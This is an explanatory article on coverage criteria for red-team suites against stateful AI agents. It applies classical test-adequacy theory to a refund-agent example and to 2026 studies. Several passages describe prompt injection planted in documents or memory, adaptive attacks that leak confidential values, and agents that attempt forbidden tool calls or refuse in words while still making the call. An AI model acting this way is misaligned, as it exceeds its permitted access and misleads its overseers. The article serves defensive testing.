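# Coverage criteria for adversarial testing of stateful AI agents

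## Stateful agents, red-team suites and test adequacy

A coverage criterion is a rule for judging how thorough a set of tests is. It specifies what the tests must exercise and what counts as exercising each item. Software researchers have studied such rules since the mid-1970s, largely to help programmers decide when they can stop testing. People who test AI agents now face the same decision with red-team suites, which are sets of attacks used to find unsafe behaviour before a real attacker does. The decision is harder for agents than for most programs because an agent's response to a message depends on what has happened so far. A suite can therefore contain thousands of attacks that all test the agent in the same few situations.

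### What an agent is and where its state lives

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, together with the program that runs the loop, called the harness. *History Anchors* (2026), a paper on how earlier behaviour steers later decisions, describes the usual loop, in which the model reads a history of tool use and picks the next tool to call, and the result goes back into the text for the next round. The text the model reads before each step is its context. It contains the developer's instructions, the conversation, the tool results and anything the harness has recalled from memory.

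The harness manages context and memory, enforces guardrails, sequences the work and connects the model to its tools, according to Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*. They put the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, at more than 196,000 lines of code.

An agent is stateful when its past can change how it responds to the same input. Much of that past is stored in the context, but some is in persistent memory, which carries over between sessions, as Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriGrey*, a paper on testing agents for security holes. A sentence planted in memory on Monday can therefore affect what the agent does on Thursday. The harness also stores state in program variables, such as a flag recording that a customer has passed an identity check, and the outside environment holds more in files, account balances and sent emails. Opening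 a new conversation before each test clears the context but may leave all the other state unchanged.

Developers' own tests often leave much of the harness code that depends on the model's output untested. Xiong and colleagues studied this code in ten widely used open-source agents and found that existing tests ran 44% of its lines on average, with a range of 5% to 93% across agents. When the researchers planted small artificial faults in the code, the tests caught about a third of them.

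### The same message in two histories

Suppose a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. In one version of the episode, the agent checks what is running and finds a video editor. In another, it finds a monitor for an intensive care unit. Only the tool result differs, but shutting down the computer would be a minor nuisance in the first case and could endanger a patient in the second. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, started from 157 recorded agent runs, changed one risk-relevant feature at a time, cut each run off at the point of decision and had a model produce the next step. Removing the chance to review an action before it took effect made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe. The model may not have acted differently in these cases, since the same action can be fine with a confirmation step and reckless without one.

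An agent's history can affect its safety even when that history has no bearing on the request. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, wrote 400 harmful requests and presented each one after zero to twenty ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance or listing files. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 5.7% of the requests when they came first and on 57.8% after twenty tasks. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 improved from 82.9% to 91.8%, and all seven models tested were safer after twenty tasks than after none.

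These were open-weight models of modest size, and the effect might shrink or reverse in stronger ones. The direction of the effect hardly matters for coverage. Harmless small talk with a tool changed the result by up to 52 percentage points. Existing safety benchmarks typically present the threat as the only task in a session, as Sun and colleagues point out, so they test many requests in one situation.

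### Suites, traces and oracles

Each test case in a red-team suite is a sequence of inputs with a rule for judging the result. The inputs can come from the user or from material the agent reads during the task, such as a doctored invoice or web page.

A trace is the ordered record of one run's inputs, tool calls and outputs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call it a trajectory and include the agent's written reasoning. They argue that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. For example, an agent may misread an instruction in its first step and show no sign of trouble until much later.

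The oracle is the rule, program or judge that decides whether the behaviour was acceptable, and for agents it has to check the trace. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes that a model can refuse in its reply while still making the forbidden tool call. An oracle that checked only the reply would pass it. The opposite mistake is to count an attack as successful because the agent seemed to go along with it. *GreyZone* (2026), which ran red-teaming services against complete applications, guards against this with explicit success criteria. In one banking scenario, only a completed transaction counted as a success. In another episode, the application rejected the first request but eventually leaked confidential values after the attacking service adapted, so an oracle that stopped at the rejection would have recorded a pass.

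Even with the whole trace, a tester can find it hard to reach a verdict. Huo and colleagues observe that the same query may produce different, equally acceptable responses on different runs, so the tester cannot simply compare the output with one expected answer.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counted as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on a definition of success, a distribution over attackers' goals, and conditions such as the attacker's resources. The judge only approximates the definition of success. Two rates are comparable when the quantities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and both rates are valid measurements of them. Published work often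 doesn't meet these conditions.

The choice of evaluator alone can greatly change test results. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight evaluators on identical model outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff could change the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiments covered only two models and one set of English prompts, but they are enough to show that the problem exists.

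Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate depends on which attacks were tried, because those make up its denominator. Suppose two suites each run 200 attacks on a customer-service agent, and six attacks succeed in each. The first suite runs every attack before the customer's identity is verified. The second spreads its attacks over conversations before and after the identity check, including some with a refund pending and some with a refund approved. The success rate is 3% for both, even though the first suite never tests the agent in a state where it could pay anyone.

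Public benchmarks have gaps on this scale. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) mapped three major benchmarks onto a 24-cell grid of attack targets and techniques. Together they covered six cells, with no overlap. Private suites may well cover more. Searching harder for successful attacks does not necessarily increase coverage, because a search rewarded only for success tends to repeat what has already worked. *AutoPI* (2026) makes this point about automated red teaming and recommends reporting coverage alongside the success rate.

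*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security firm's research lab, calculates how strong the evidence is when a model does no harm on any of 520 prompts. If the two hypotheses are that the model does harm on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%, this result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.07, which is strong evidence against it. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, which is almost no evidence. Both figures assume that the prompts behave like roughly independent draws at the harm rate in question. If all 520 prompts come at the start of a conversation, the calculation doesn't apply to the harm rate an hour in.

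### Obligations and witnesses

To say what a suite has left untried, a tester first needs a list of what there was to try. The items on the list are obligations. A witness rule then says what evidence in a trace shows that a test exercised a given obligation. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, write this down for a suite X, a finite set of obligations O and a witness rule W:

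Cov(X, O, W) = |{ω ∈ O : W(x, ω) holds for some x ∈ X}| / |O|

Coverage is the fraction of obligations that at least one test witnesses. If there are no obligations, coverage is defined as 1.

The running example is a small airline helpdesk with three cooperating agents and two tools. The 13 obligations are to reach all three agents, observe the two permitted pairings of agent and tool in use, probe the four forbidden pairings, and observe the four handover routes between agents. A suite that meets ten of these obligations has coverage of 10/13, or 77%.

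The witness rule, which determines when a test covers an obligation, needs as much care as the list of obligations. For example, the triage agent may be forbidden to use the seat-changing tool. Any test about baggage allowances will end without the triage agent having changed a seat, but that shouldn't count as testing the restriction. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore require an explicit record, such as a blocked call or a refusal. In their experiments on ten workflows, however, they counted a forbidden pairing only if an adversarial request got the agent to attempt the forbidden call, which happened for 23 of 248. A low number under this rule is good news about the agent, but it isn't much evidence of how many restrictions the suite seriously probed. Under the explicit-record rule, a low number would suggest that the suite had tested few of them.

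Witnessing also doesn't depend on the oracle's verdict. A test that exercises an obligation covers it whether the agent passes the test or gives a dangerous response.

The formula does not specify which obligations to choose, and ordinary software testing practices offer limited help. Programmers often count branches, the places where code can go one way or another. Zhang and colleagues object that an agent can run the same harness code while reading a file and while overwriting it, because the model's choice of tool determines the behaviour that matters. Branch counts can still help find untested harness code, as in the work of Xiong and colleagues, but they are a poor measure of the range of things an agent might do. Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted adequacy standard for agents exists and that practitioners judge adequacy project by project.

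Once a tester has settled on a criterion, it can do three jobs, which Zhu, Hall and May set out in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997:

- As a stopping rule, it takes a program, a specification and a test set and returns true or false. Testing may end when the answer is true.
- As a measurement, it returns a number between 0 and 1. Any threshold on that number, such as 90%, gives a stopping rule.
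- As a generator, it takes only the program and the specification and returns the test sets that would be adequate. In practice this means that each unwitnessed obligation is a target for the next test.

Zhu and colleagues add that a criterion determines what testers must observe. If the obligations concern tool calls, testers can't measure them from a log of the agent's replies. It is better to check that the logs record the right data before running the tests.

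### Conditions on an adequate test

The most ambitious criterion would guarantee that a program is correct if it passes an adequate test. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, showed that a criterion guarantees this if it is both reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if the program passes either all of the test sets that satisfy it or none of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion would reveal that error.

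If a criterion has both properties, a program that passes one adequate test set contains no errors. Suppose it did contain an error. By validity, some adequate test set would make the program fail. By reliability, every adequate test set would then make it fail, which contradicts the pass.

Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers soon showed no computable criterion could guarantee both reliability and validity. The two properties are also linked, because a criterion whose test sets all miss the error still counts as reliable, since its results always agree. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement, or even every path through a program, is not usually enough for reliability.

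Later work asked for less. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, dropped the link with correctness and proposed eight axioms that any sensible criterion based on a program's code should satisfy:

1. Applicability: every program has some adequate test set, and a finite one.
2. Non-exhaustive applicability: for at least one program, a test set short of all possible inputs is adequate.
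3. Monotonicity: adding tests to an adequate set leaves it adequate.
4. Inadequate empty set: running no tests is never adequate.
5. Antiextensionality: a test set can be adequate for one program and inadequate for another that computes the same function.
6. General multiple change: the same can happen with two programs of the same shape, which differ only in details such as constants and arithmetic operators.
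7. Antidecomposition: a test set can be adequate for a whole program while the values it feeds to one component are inadequate for that component.
8. Anticomposition: tests can be adequate for each of two parts and inadequate for the two run in sequence.

Monotonicity means that adding tests to an adequate set leaves it adequate, and it explains why adequacy has to be separate from correctness. If a monotonic criterion also required the program to pass every test, no faulty program could ever count as adequately tested. Adding a test that exposes the fault to an adequate set would produce a larger set that must be adequate by monotonicity but can't be, because the program fails it. Weyuker kept monotonicity and dropped the requirement to pass, which suits red teaming well because a suite that finds ten holes may be excellent.

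Applicability causes the most trouble. If tests have run 80% of a program's branches, the rest may need better tests or may be unreachable by any input, and there is no general way to tell which. Agents present the same problem. Kahani and Bagherzadeh allowed five attempts per obligation and saw 45 of the 65 permitted pairings of agent and tool in use. The other 20 might be unreachable in practice, or five attempts might have been too few.

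Antidecomposition and anticomposition also apply to agents. Even if a program is thoroughly tested, a sorting routine inside it has hardly been tested if it only ever receives sorted lists. Much the same is true of a guardrail that receives only polite requests. Conversely, testing a model and its harness separately doesn't show what happens when one drives the other. Weyuker also held that a criterion shouldn't skip features just because users supposedly would never use them, since such features "have a way of becoming used". This is even more likely when an attacker chooses the inputs.

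The axioms do not fit agents in every respect, because Weyuker assumed programs that take all their input at the start and give all their output at the end. An agent takes an input, responds, and may be in a different state when it takes the next input. A description of an agent therefore has to include its state.

### A refund agent with four states

The standard model is a finite state machine with outputs, or Mealy machine, named after George Mealy, who described it in the 1950s. It has a finite set of states S with one starting state, a finite set of inputs I, a finite set of outputs Z, and two functions. The function δ maps a state and an input to the next state, and λ maps the same pair to an output. For each input in a sequence, the machine applies both functions to its current state and that input, produces the output, and moves to the next state, keeping no other record of its past.

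One example is an agent that handles refunds for a shop. Its designers declare four states: unverified (U), verified (V), refund proposed (P) and refund approved (A). The agent starts in U and can receive six kinds of input. Each cell below gives the output, then the next state.

| Input | Unverified (U) | Verified (V) | Refund proposed (P) | Refund approved (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid identity details | confirmed → V | confirmed → V | confirmed → P | confirmed → A |
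| Invalid identity details | rejected → U | rejected → U | rejected → U | rejected → U |
| Refund request | refused → U | proposed → P | pending → P | paid → V |
| Supervisor approval | nothing to approve → U | nothing to approve → V | approval recorded → A | nothing to approve → A |
| Change of payout account | change refused → U | change accepted → V | change accepted → V | change accepted → V |
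| Outside document | summary → U | summary → V | summary → P | summary → A |

The agent responds to a refund request differently in each of the four columns, and it pays out in only one of them. In an ordinary successful conversation, the customer gives valid details and asks for a refund, a supervisor approves it, and the customer asks again. The outputs are "confirmed", "proposed", "approval recorded" and "paid", and the agent passes through V, P and A and back to V. If a request to change the payout account comes just after the approval, the agent accepts the change, cancels the refund and returns to V, so the final request only opens a new proposal. Without that cancellation, anyone who took over the conversation after the approval could redirect the money to themselves.

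The table has four states and six inputs, so it has 24 cells, and each is a natural candidate for an obligation. Testers of finite state machines have long used a similar criterion, transition coverage, which *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) lists among the classical criteria derived from a specification. The bottom row may be the most interesting one for a red team, even though its output is the same throughout and it never changes the state. An attacker can plant instructions in an outside document, and this row rules out any effect on the declared state, whatever the document contains.

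The table specifies how the agent ought to behave. In the running system, "verified" might be a flag in the harness that the model cannot alter, or only a line in the conversation recording that the details matched. Two customers can both be in V after very different conversations. If the difference affects what the agent does next, it is part of the agent's latent state, which is everything in the history that influences future behaviour, whether or not anyone has written it down. It is harder to determine whether four declared states, or any finite number, can represent all of that than to draw up the table.

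## State and transition coverage of a declared workflow

A tester can use the refund agent's table to count the states and transitions to cover. State coverage, the weakest of the usual criteria, requires a suite to reach every declared state. One ordinary conversation can do this. The agent starts in U, and valid identity details, a refund request and a supervisor's approval take it through V and P to A. Those three inputs give 100% state coverage but exercise only three of the 24 transitions.

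Transition coverage requires tests to exercise all 24 of the refund agent's transitions, one for each of the six inputs in each of the four states. Transition-pair coverage requires tests to exercise every two transitions that can occur in succession. Any of the six inputs can follow any transition, so there are 24 × 6 = 144 pairs. Testers also call these criteria 0-switch and 1-switch coverage. In general, N-switch coverage requires tests to exercise every sequence of N + 1 transitions, and this agent has 4 × 6^(N+1) such sequences.

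| Criterion | What a suite must exercise | Obligations for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | every state | 4 |
| Transition coverage (0-switch) | every input in every state | 24 |
| Transition-pair coverage (1-switch) | every two successive transitions | 144 |
| 2-switch coverage | every three successive transitions | 864 |
| Path coverage | every path through the machine | infinitely many |

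Path coverage is impossible here because the transitions form loops that a customer can repeat any number of times. In *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation*, Rechtberger, Bures and Ahmed (2022) compare 14 criteria by subsumption. One criterion subsumes another if every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Pair coverage subsumes transition coverage, which subsumes state coverage. They caution that a suite's ability to find defects is more complex and also depends on how thoroughly the tester carries out each step.

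For agents, their definition of a transition needs a small change to include the input, as the count of 24 does. They define a transition as an ordered pair of states, so two different inputs that lead from A to V count as one. By that definition, the refund agent has only 12 transitions, and a suite can cover the step from A to V by paying a refund, without trying to change the payout account after approval.

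### Generating a transition tour

A transition tour is an input sequence that takes every transition at least once and ends in the state where it began. Németh and Lugosi (2021), in *Test generation algorithm for the All-Transition-State criteria of Finite State Machines*, describe how to compute the shortest one. The task is a version of the Chinese postman problem, in which a postman has to walk every street in a district and get home with as little extra walking as possible. It requires a deterministic machine in which every state is reachable from every other, and it has two steps:

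1. Balance the graph. A route can use every transition exactly once and return to its start only if each state has as many transitions leading in as leading out. In the refund agent, six transitions lead out of every state, but eight lead into U and V and only four into P and A. The algorithm fixes this by repeating as few transitions as possible. Here it adds two uses of valid details in U, four refund requests in V and two approvals in P.
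2. Walk the balanced graph. The route may leave a state by any unused transition, as long as the last exit from each state leads back towards the start.

For the refund agent this gives a tour of 32 steps: the 24 transitions and eight repeats. One such tour is:

| Steps | Inputs, in order | State after each |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | refund request, approval, account change, document, invalid details | U, U, U, U, U |
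| 6–10 | valid details, valid details, approval, account change, document | V, V, V, V, V |
| 11–15 | refund request, valid details, refund request, document, invalid details | P, P, P, P, U |
| 16–20 | valid details, refund request, account change, refund request, approval | V, P, V, P, A |
| 21–24 | valid details, approval, document, refund request | A, A, A, V |
| 25–27 | refund request, approval, invalid details | P, A, U |
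| 28–32 | valid details, refund request, approval, account change, invalid details | V, P, A, V, U |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya, 2026) compared GraphWalker, a tool that generates tests by walking a graph, with five language models that wrote the paths directly. The four graphs ranged from a traffic light controller with 18 transitions to a test-management website with 259. To cover every transition, GraphWalker needed an average of 6,916 steps with its random strategy and 524 with its "quick random" strategy. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 300 steps but 96.3% coverage.

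That coverage figure comes from lenient scoring: whenever a path contained a step that the graph didn't allow, the evaluation restarted from a known state and gave credit for the valid parts. On a banking website, Claude's paths reached full coverage although only 46 of 225 passed. An exact tour algorithm never produces an invalid step. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of states, but it is still practical for the largest of these graphs, which has 129 states.

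### A fault that a tour can miss

A single transition can have an output fault, where the system gives the wrong reply, or a transfer fault, where it gives the right reply but moves to the wrong state. A tour takes every transition, so it exposes any output fault. *Test selection based on finite state model* (1991) notes the same of the classical methods in general. A transfer fault shows up only if a later reply differs from the expected one.

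Suppose the refund agent has one transfer fault. When a customer changes the payout account after approval, the agent gives the expected reply, that it has accepted the change and cancelled the refund, but it stays in A. At the next refund request, the agent pays out to the new account, allowing the theft that the cancellation is meant to prevent.

The tour above doesn't find the fault. The account change comes at step 31, and the agent gives the expected reply. Step 32 is a failed identity check, which sends the agent to U from any state. All 32 replies match the table, so the tester reports that the suite covered 24 of 24 transitions. That figure is wrong because the tester believes step 32 tried a failed identity check in V, but the faulty agent was still in A and never took that transition.

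A tour catches this fault only by chance. Steps 24 and 31 both lead from A to V, so swapping their inputs gives another valid tour of 32 steps. In the swapped tour, a refund request follows the account change, and the agent pays when it should only propose. However, the swapped tour misses a fault that the original detects, in which the agent stays in A after paying and would pay the same refund twice.

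Each of the 24 transitions could lead to any of three wrong states, so there are 72 possible single transfer faults. The original tour catches 47 of them. In one of the 25 it misses, the agent mistakes an outside document for a supervisor's approval. The document arrives at step 14, while a refund is waiting for approval, and the failed identity check at step 15 removes the evidence.

Transition pairs catch both faults. One of the 144 pairs is an account change in A followed by a refund request in V, where the second reply should be "proposed" but the faulty agent replies "paid". Another is a document in P followed by a refund request, where the correct reply is "pending". These pairs expose the faults because a refund request gets a different reply in each of the four states. If no single input could distinguish V from A, pair coverage could miss the payout fault too, which is why suites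 with guarantees use longer separating sequences.

Tours do better on some machines. Németh and Lugosi tried all 36 possible single transfer faults in a four-state, 12-transition model of how an internet phone registers with a server. A 19-step tour caught 32 of them. A 47-step suite from their own algorithm, which revisits the states by different routes, caught 35. Cavalli, Prokopenko and Yevtushenko found that, in systems made of several machines, suites covering every transition of each component caught 92% of faults, although this figure includes output faults, which are easier to find.

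The refund agent's 65% is low partly because three of its six inputs get the same reply in every state. When an agent replies in much the same way whatever its state, testers have few chances to notice that it is in the wrong one. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a tester who sees only the chat can't find a fault that never appears in the text. If the refund agent paid the money but replied that the refund was pending, the tester would need the tool log or the account balance to detect the fault.

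### Agents, tools and handovers as a graph

Few agents come with a table like the refund agent's. Developers do have to specify which agents exist, which tools each one may call and which agents can hand a conversation to which others. Kahani and Bagherzadeh derive obligations from that information. Their program reads the source code of a workflow written with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and extracts a graph:

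G = (V_A, V_T, E_allow, E_restrict, E_del)

V_A is the set of agents and V_T the set of tools. E_allow contains the permitted pairings of agent and tool, E_restrict contains the forbidden ones, and E_del contains the handovers between agents, which the paper calls delegations. The graph is "typed" because it distinguishes these kinds of node and edge. The four criteria are agent coverage, allowed-tool coverage, restricted-tool coverage and delegation coverage, one for each kind of obligation in the airline helpdesk example. They apply only to agents that the conversation can reach from its starting point.

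For each obligation, a language model writes a user message meant to trigger it, without naming the tool or agent. The test program runs the message and checks the trace for the evidence. If the evidence is missing, the program reports what happened to the language model, which writes another message, up to a maximum of five attempts. In one workflow, the goal was a handover from a general assistant to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three messages asked for help in Spanish, and the general assistant answered them itself. The fourth message, which asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, triggered the handover.

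The ten workflows have 49 reachable agents, 65 permitted pairings, 248 forbidden pairings and 41 handovers, which makes 403 obligations. Stand-ins replaced the real tools, so the tests measured what the agents tried to do. The results don't include agent coverage:

| Workflow | Agents | Allowed tools used | Handovers observed | Restricted calls elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 3 | 2/2 | 4/4 | 0/4 |
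| Message filter | 3 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Social media | 2 | 3/3 | 1/1 | 2/3 |
| Deep research clone | 3 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| ydmitry deep research | 4 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Research bot | 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0/12 |
| Value investment | 4 | 13/24 | 3/3 | 4/12 |
| Autopitch | 7 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 3/36 |
| Financial research | 7 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 7/42 |
| Octagon VC agents | 12 | 11/12 | 9/11 | 6/132 |
| Total | 49 | 45/65 | 31/41 | 23/248 |

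The totals above come from the paper's tables, where they match the sums of the rows. The abstract instead gives 54 of 75 for allowed tools and 36 of 48 for handovers.

Eleven of the 20 missed tool permissions belong to the value-investment workflow. Many of them were handover objects that the extraction program had listed as tools. The test program couldn't call them, so no message could have covered them. They are examples of the unreachable obligations that make Weyuker's applicability axiom hard to satisfy.

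Other misses were due to a tool's distance from the agent that receives the user's message. In the ydmitry workflow, the tests missed tools that were two handovers away. The test writer controls only the user's message, and each agent along the way decides where to send the conversation, so one message has to prompt two correct decisions without naming any agent. In the four workflows where every tool was at most one handover away, the tests covered all seven permissions. Some misses also occurred because two specialists had similar roles and the coordinating agent chose the one the test did not target.

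Every result comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, both wrote the tests and powered the agents. A stronger test writer might reach more of the graph, and stronger agents might break fewer restrictions. A repeat with the same model could also give different numbers. Huo and colleagues warn that a single execution may not adequately show how an agent behaves in a scenario.

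A test can also cover an obligation when the agent's answer is bad. In a further experiment, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the airline tools return malformed data. The tests passed because the agents still called the right tools and didn't crash, but the agents sometimes turned the malformed data into plausible-looking content.

### Restrictions that nobody broke

More than 60% of the 403 obligations are negative, meaning they concern something an agent should not do. In all ten workflows, the permissions and restrictions add up to every possible pairing of agent and tool, so a restriction seems to be any tool the developer didn't give an agent, whether or not anyone thought about forbidding it. The number of restrictions therefore grows quickly. Octagon, with 12 agents, 12 tools and 12 permissions, has 132. Testing restrictions is slow because each one that holds takes all five attempts. Octagon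 accounted for nearly half of the experiment's running time of about 11 hours.

This also affects how serious a violation is. For each restricted tool, the test program provided a stand-in that recorded any attempted call and returned a refusal. In the deployed workflow, the agent may have no such tool. An attempted call shows that the model would step outside its role if it could. Developers would want to know that before adding a tool, but it isn't necessarily a vulnerability in the current system.

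The other 225 restrictions are harder to interpret. The experiment counted only attempted calls, so it shows only that none of up to five messages led the agent to attempt the forbidden call. In some cases, the restricted agent may have received a request that invited the call and declined it, which is evidence that the restriction holds. In others, the request may have gone to a different agent that was allowed to use the tool, which is evidence of good routing but doesn't test the restriction. Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe this happening on the airline helpdesk, where requests to change a seat tended to reach the booking agent.

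The violation rate depends heavily on how often the agents faced the choice and declined. If they did so in all 225 cases, they broke 23 of 248 tested restrictions, or 9%. If they did so in only 50, they broke 23 of 73, or 32%.

The count of 23 is slightly too low. One airline test tried to make the booking agent use the tool for answering common questions, but the triage agent, which is also forbidden to use that tool, attempted to call it instead. The paper lists this as an off-target attempt and still gives the workflow zero out of four. Under the paper's coverage formula, any test can witness any obligation, so the score should be one out of four. Off-target attempts appear only for this workflow, so the true total across all ten workflows is at least 24.

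A tester could avoid most of this confusion by recording one of three results for each restriction:

- The agent attempted the forbidden call.
- The agent handled a request that invited the call and didn't attempt it.
- No such request reached the agent.

The traces already show which agents ran, so this would take little extra work. Coverage would then be the share of restrictions that the suite actually probed, and the violation rate would be a separate figure. Five failed attempts would still be weak evidence that a restriction holds. If each attempt had an independent 45% chance of eliciting the forbidden call, all five would fail about one time in 20.

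Classical state testing also covers negative tests unevenly. TMAP's *State Transition Testing*, a guide for practising testers, calls for tests of both valid and invalid transitions, while Rechtberger and colleagues leave tests of illegal transitions out of their comparison. The refund agent's table has an entry for every input in every state, which makes many negative obligations easy to handle. For example, a refund request in U is an ordinary transition, and the reply "refused" is its witness. The outside-document row is harder to test because the state should not change. To check that it hasn't, the tester has to send another input, such as a refund request, and look at the reply.

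### The code behind the transitions

In a real refund agent, the payout fault could come from a few lines of harness code. The model outputs a request to change the account, and the harness updates the account, clears the approval and returns a message. If a programmer leaves out the line that clears the approval, the agent stays in A. Xiong and colleagues found that developers' own tests often don't run this kind of code, so they can miss the mistake.

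The researchers chose ten open-source agents with at least 10,000 GitHub stars, a recent release and a runnable test suite. They used program analysis to trace where each model call's output could go, and marked all the harness code that used this output or ran only because of it. On average, this code made up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, probably because the harness has to make many decisions about the model's output.

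The developers' tests ran 41% of these branches, slightly lower than the share of lines they ran. About 38% of the faults the researchers planted in this code went undetected because no test ran the affected part, and another 26% because the tests that ran it still passed.

To find out which decisions went untested, the researchers sampled 700 conditions from this code and classified them by hand. The tests exercised every possible outcome of 26% of the conditions, some outcomes of another 25%, and no outcome of the rest. The shares with every outcome tested varied by category. The categories overlap because they come from three separate classifications:

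| Kind of condition | Every outcome tested |
|---|---|
| Policy guards | 50% |
| Checks on the content of tool calls | 43% |
| Handling of tool actions | 38% |
| Checks on the agent's accumulated context | 22% |
| Handling of tool results and other feedback | 18% |
| Error recovery | 18% |
| Orchestration of the agent's work | 14% |

Tests did best where a developer could write out a tool call or fake a policy decision directly, though the sample contained only 30 policy guards. They did worst where the test first had to bring the agent to a particular point in a longer run. A test for the payout fault would also have to do this, because the fault appears only after a verified customer has an approved refund.

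Good test tools make a large difference to coverage and bug detection. The tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent, ran 93% of its model-dependent lines, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to reusable helpers for faking model replies and tool exchanges. Their own test generator, HarnessTester, raised line coverage of model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points across the ten agents and found 88 previously unknown bugs. In a trial on 250 old bugs, the researchers pointed HarnessTester to the function or class that contained each bug, and its tests exposed 43 of them, compared with two for the best competing tools.

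### History outside the graph

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's graph of the refund agent would have one agent and perhaps four tools: an identity check, a refund tool, an account-change tool and a document reader. That makes five obligations, with no restrictions or handovers. One harmless conversation can cover all five if the customer passes the identity check, changes the payout account, shares an invoice and then gets a refund. The link between the agent and the account-change tool is the same before and after approval, so no obligation would lead a tester to the payout fault. The graph also doesn't capture memory interactions or changes in the environment, which Huo and colleagues list among the gaps in conventional criteria.

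The four-state table distinguishes an account change before approval from one after it, but it merges many histories. A customer who passed the identity check at once and one who passed after nine failures are both in state V. The 32-step tour relies on this merging. By step 31, the context contains three failed identity checks, three approvals and a paid refund. Sun and colleagues found that even ordinary earlier tasks changed how agents handled harmful requests. A language model might therefore respond differently to an account change at step 31 than to the same change in a short conversation, although the table treats both as the same transition.

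Longer sequences can recover some of the history, but the number of obligations soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in an invoice that the agent reads in V, and the instruction takes effect only if the payout account changes after approval. To expose this, a test needs the invoice, a refund request, an approval, an account change and another refund request. A criterion requiring every run of five transitions would have 31,104 obligations for this small agent, and it would still treat every outside document as the same input.

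## Test suites that catch every fault in a defined class

In conformance testing, the tester first defines a class of faulty systems and then builds a suite that every one of them will fail, so an agent that passes cannot belong to that class. Covering longer runs of transitions requires more testing but doesn't by itself establish which faults a passing agent cannot have.

### Why no finite suite catches everything

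No finite test suite can catch every faulty system, because the suite has a longest test and a system can behave correctly for that many inputs and wrongly afterwards. For example, an agent could pass the 32-step tour by following the refund table for 32 inputs, then pay every later request without approval. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) starts from this argument.

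Such an agent is plausible. Some harnesses might delete the oldest text when the context fills up, and the instruction to wait for a supervisor could be among the first text deleted.

Testers therefore have to limit the faults they promise to catch. They do this by choosing a fault domain, a set of systems that reflects their assumptions about what may have gone wrong. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every system in the domain that passes it gives the same outputs as the specification on all input sequences, including sequences far longer than any test. Goodenough and Gerhart wanted passing to prove correctness for any program, and a fault domain makes a proof possible by excluding some programs in advance.

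The usual fault domain contains all machines with at most some number of states. Even this domain can be too large to test exhaustively in practice. Edward Moore, who posed the conformance problem in 1956, used a combination lock as an example. Each correct input moves the lock one state forward, a wrong input sends it back to the start, and nothing unusual happens until someone enters the whole combination. A tester who can't see inside has to try every combination. A lock with six possible inputs and a combination of length eight needs only nine states but has about 1.7 million possible combinations.

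In 1964, F. C. Hennie showed that tests can be reasonably short if one short input sequence produces a different response from every state and faults add no states, as Lee and Yannakakis recount in *Conformance Testing*. Without such a sequence, the length of his tests could grow exponentially. He also saw that it grew exponentially with the number of states added by faults, and he called for further work on experiments where "the number of states may increase appreciably".

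### The W-method

The standard solution for a small number of extra states is the W-method. M. P. Vasilevskii proved in 1973 that suites of moderate length exist, and T. S. Chow published a practical way to construct them in 1978. The tester has a specification, such as the refund agent's table, and an implementation that can be observed only from outside. After choosing k, the largest number of extra states the implementation might have, the tester takes three steps:

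1. Find a state cover C, a set of input sequences that together reach every declared state. For the refund agent, the empty sequence reaches U and valid identity details reach V. Adding a refund request reaches P, and adding a supervisor's approval after that reaches A.
2. After each sequence in C, try every possible input sequence of length 0 to k + 1.
3. End each test with a sequence from W, a set that contains a separating sequence for every two states. If W has several members, repeat the test with each of them. The refund agent needs only one, a refund request, because it gets a different reply in each state.

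The tester resets the agent to U before each test. In *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) write the suite as C · I^(≤k+1) · W, where I is the set of inputs and the dots mean joining sequences end to end. The suite is k-complete, meaning it catches every faulty machine with at most k more states than the specification.

For the refund agent with k = 0, the formula gives 4 × (1 + 6) × 1 = 28 sequences. Some of these are duplicates or the opening part of a longer test, so the tester can drop them:

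| Extra states allowed (k) | Sequences in the formula | Conversations left to run | Total inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 21 | 75 |
| 1 | 172 | 126 | 576 |
| 2 | 1,036 | 756 | 4,212 |
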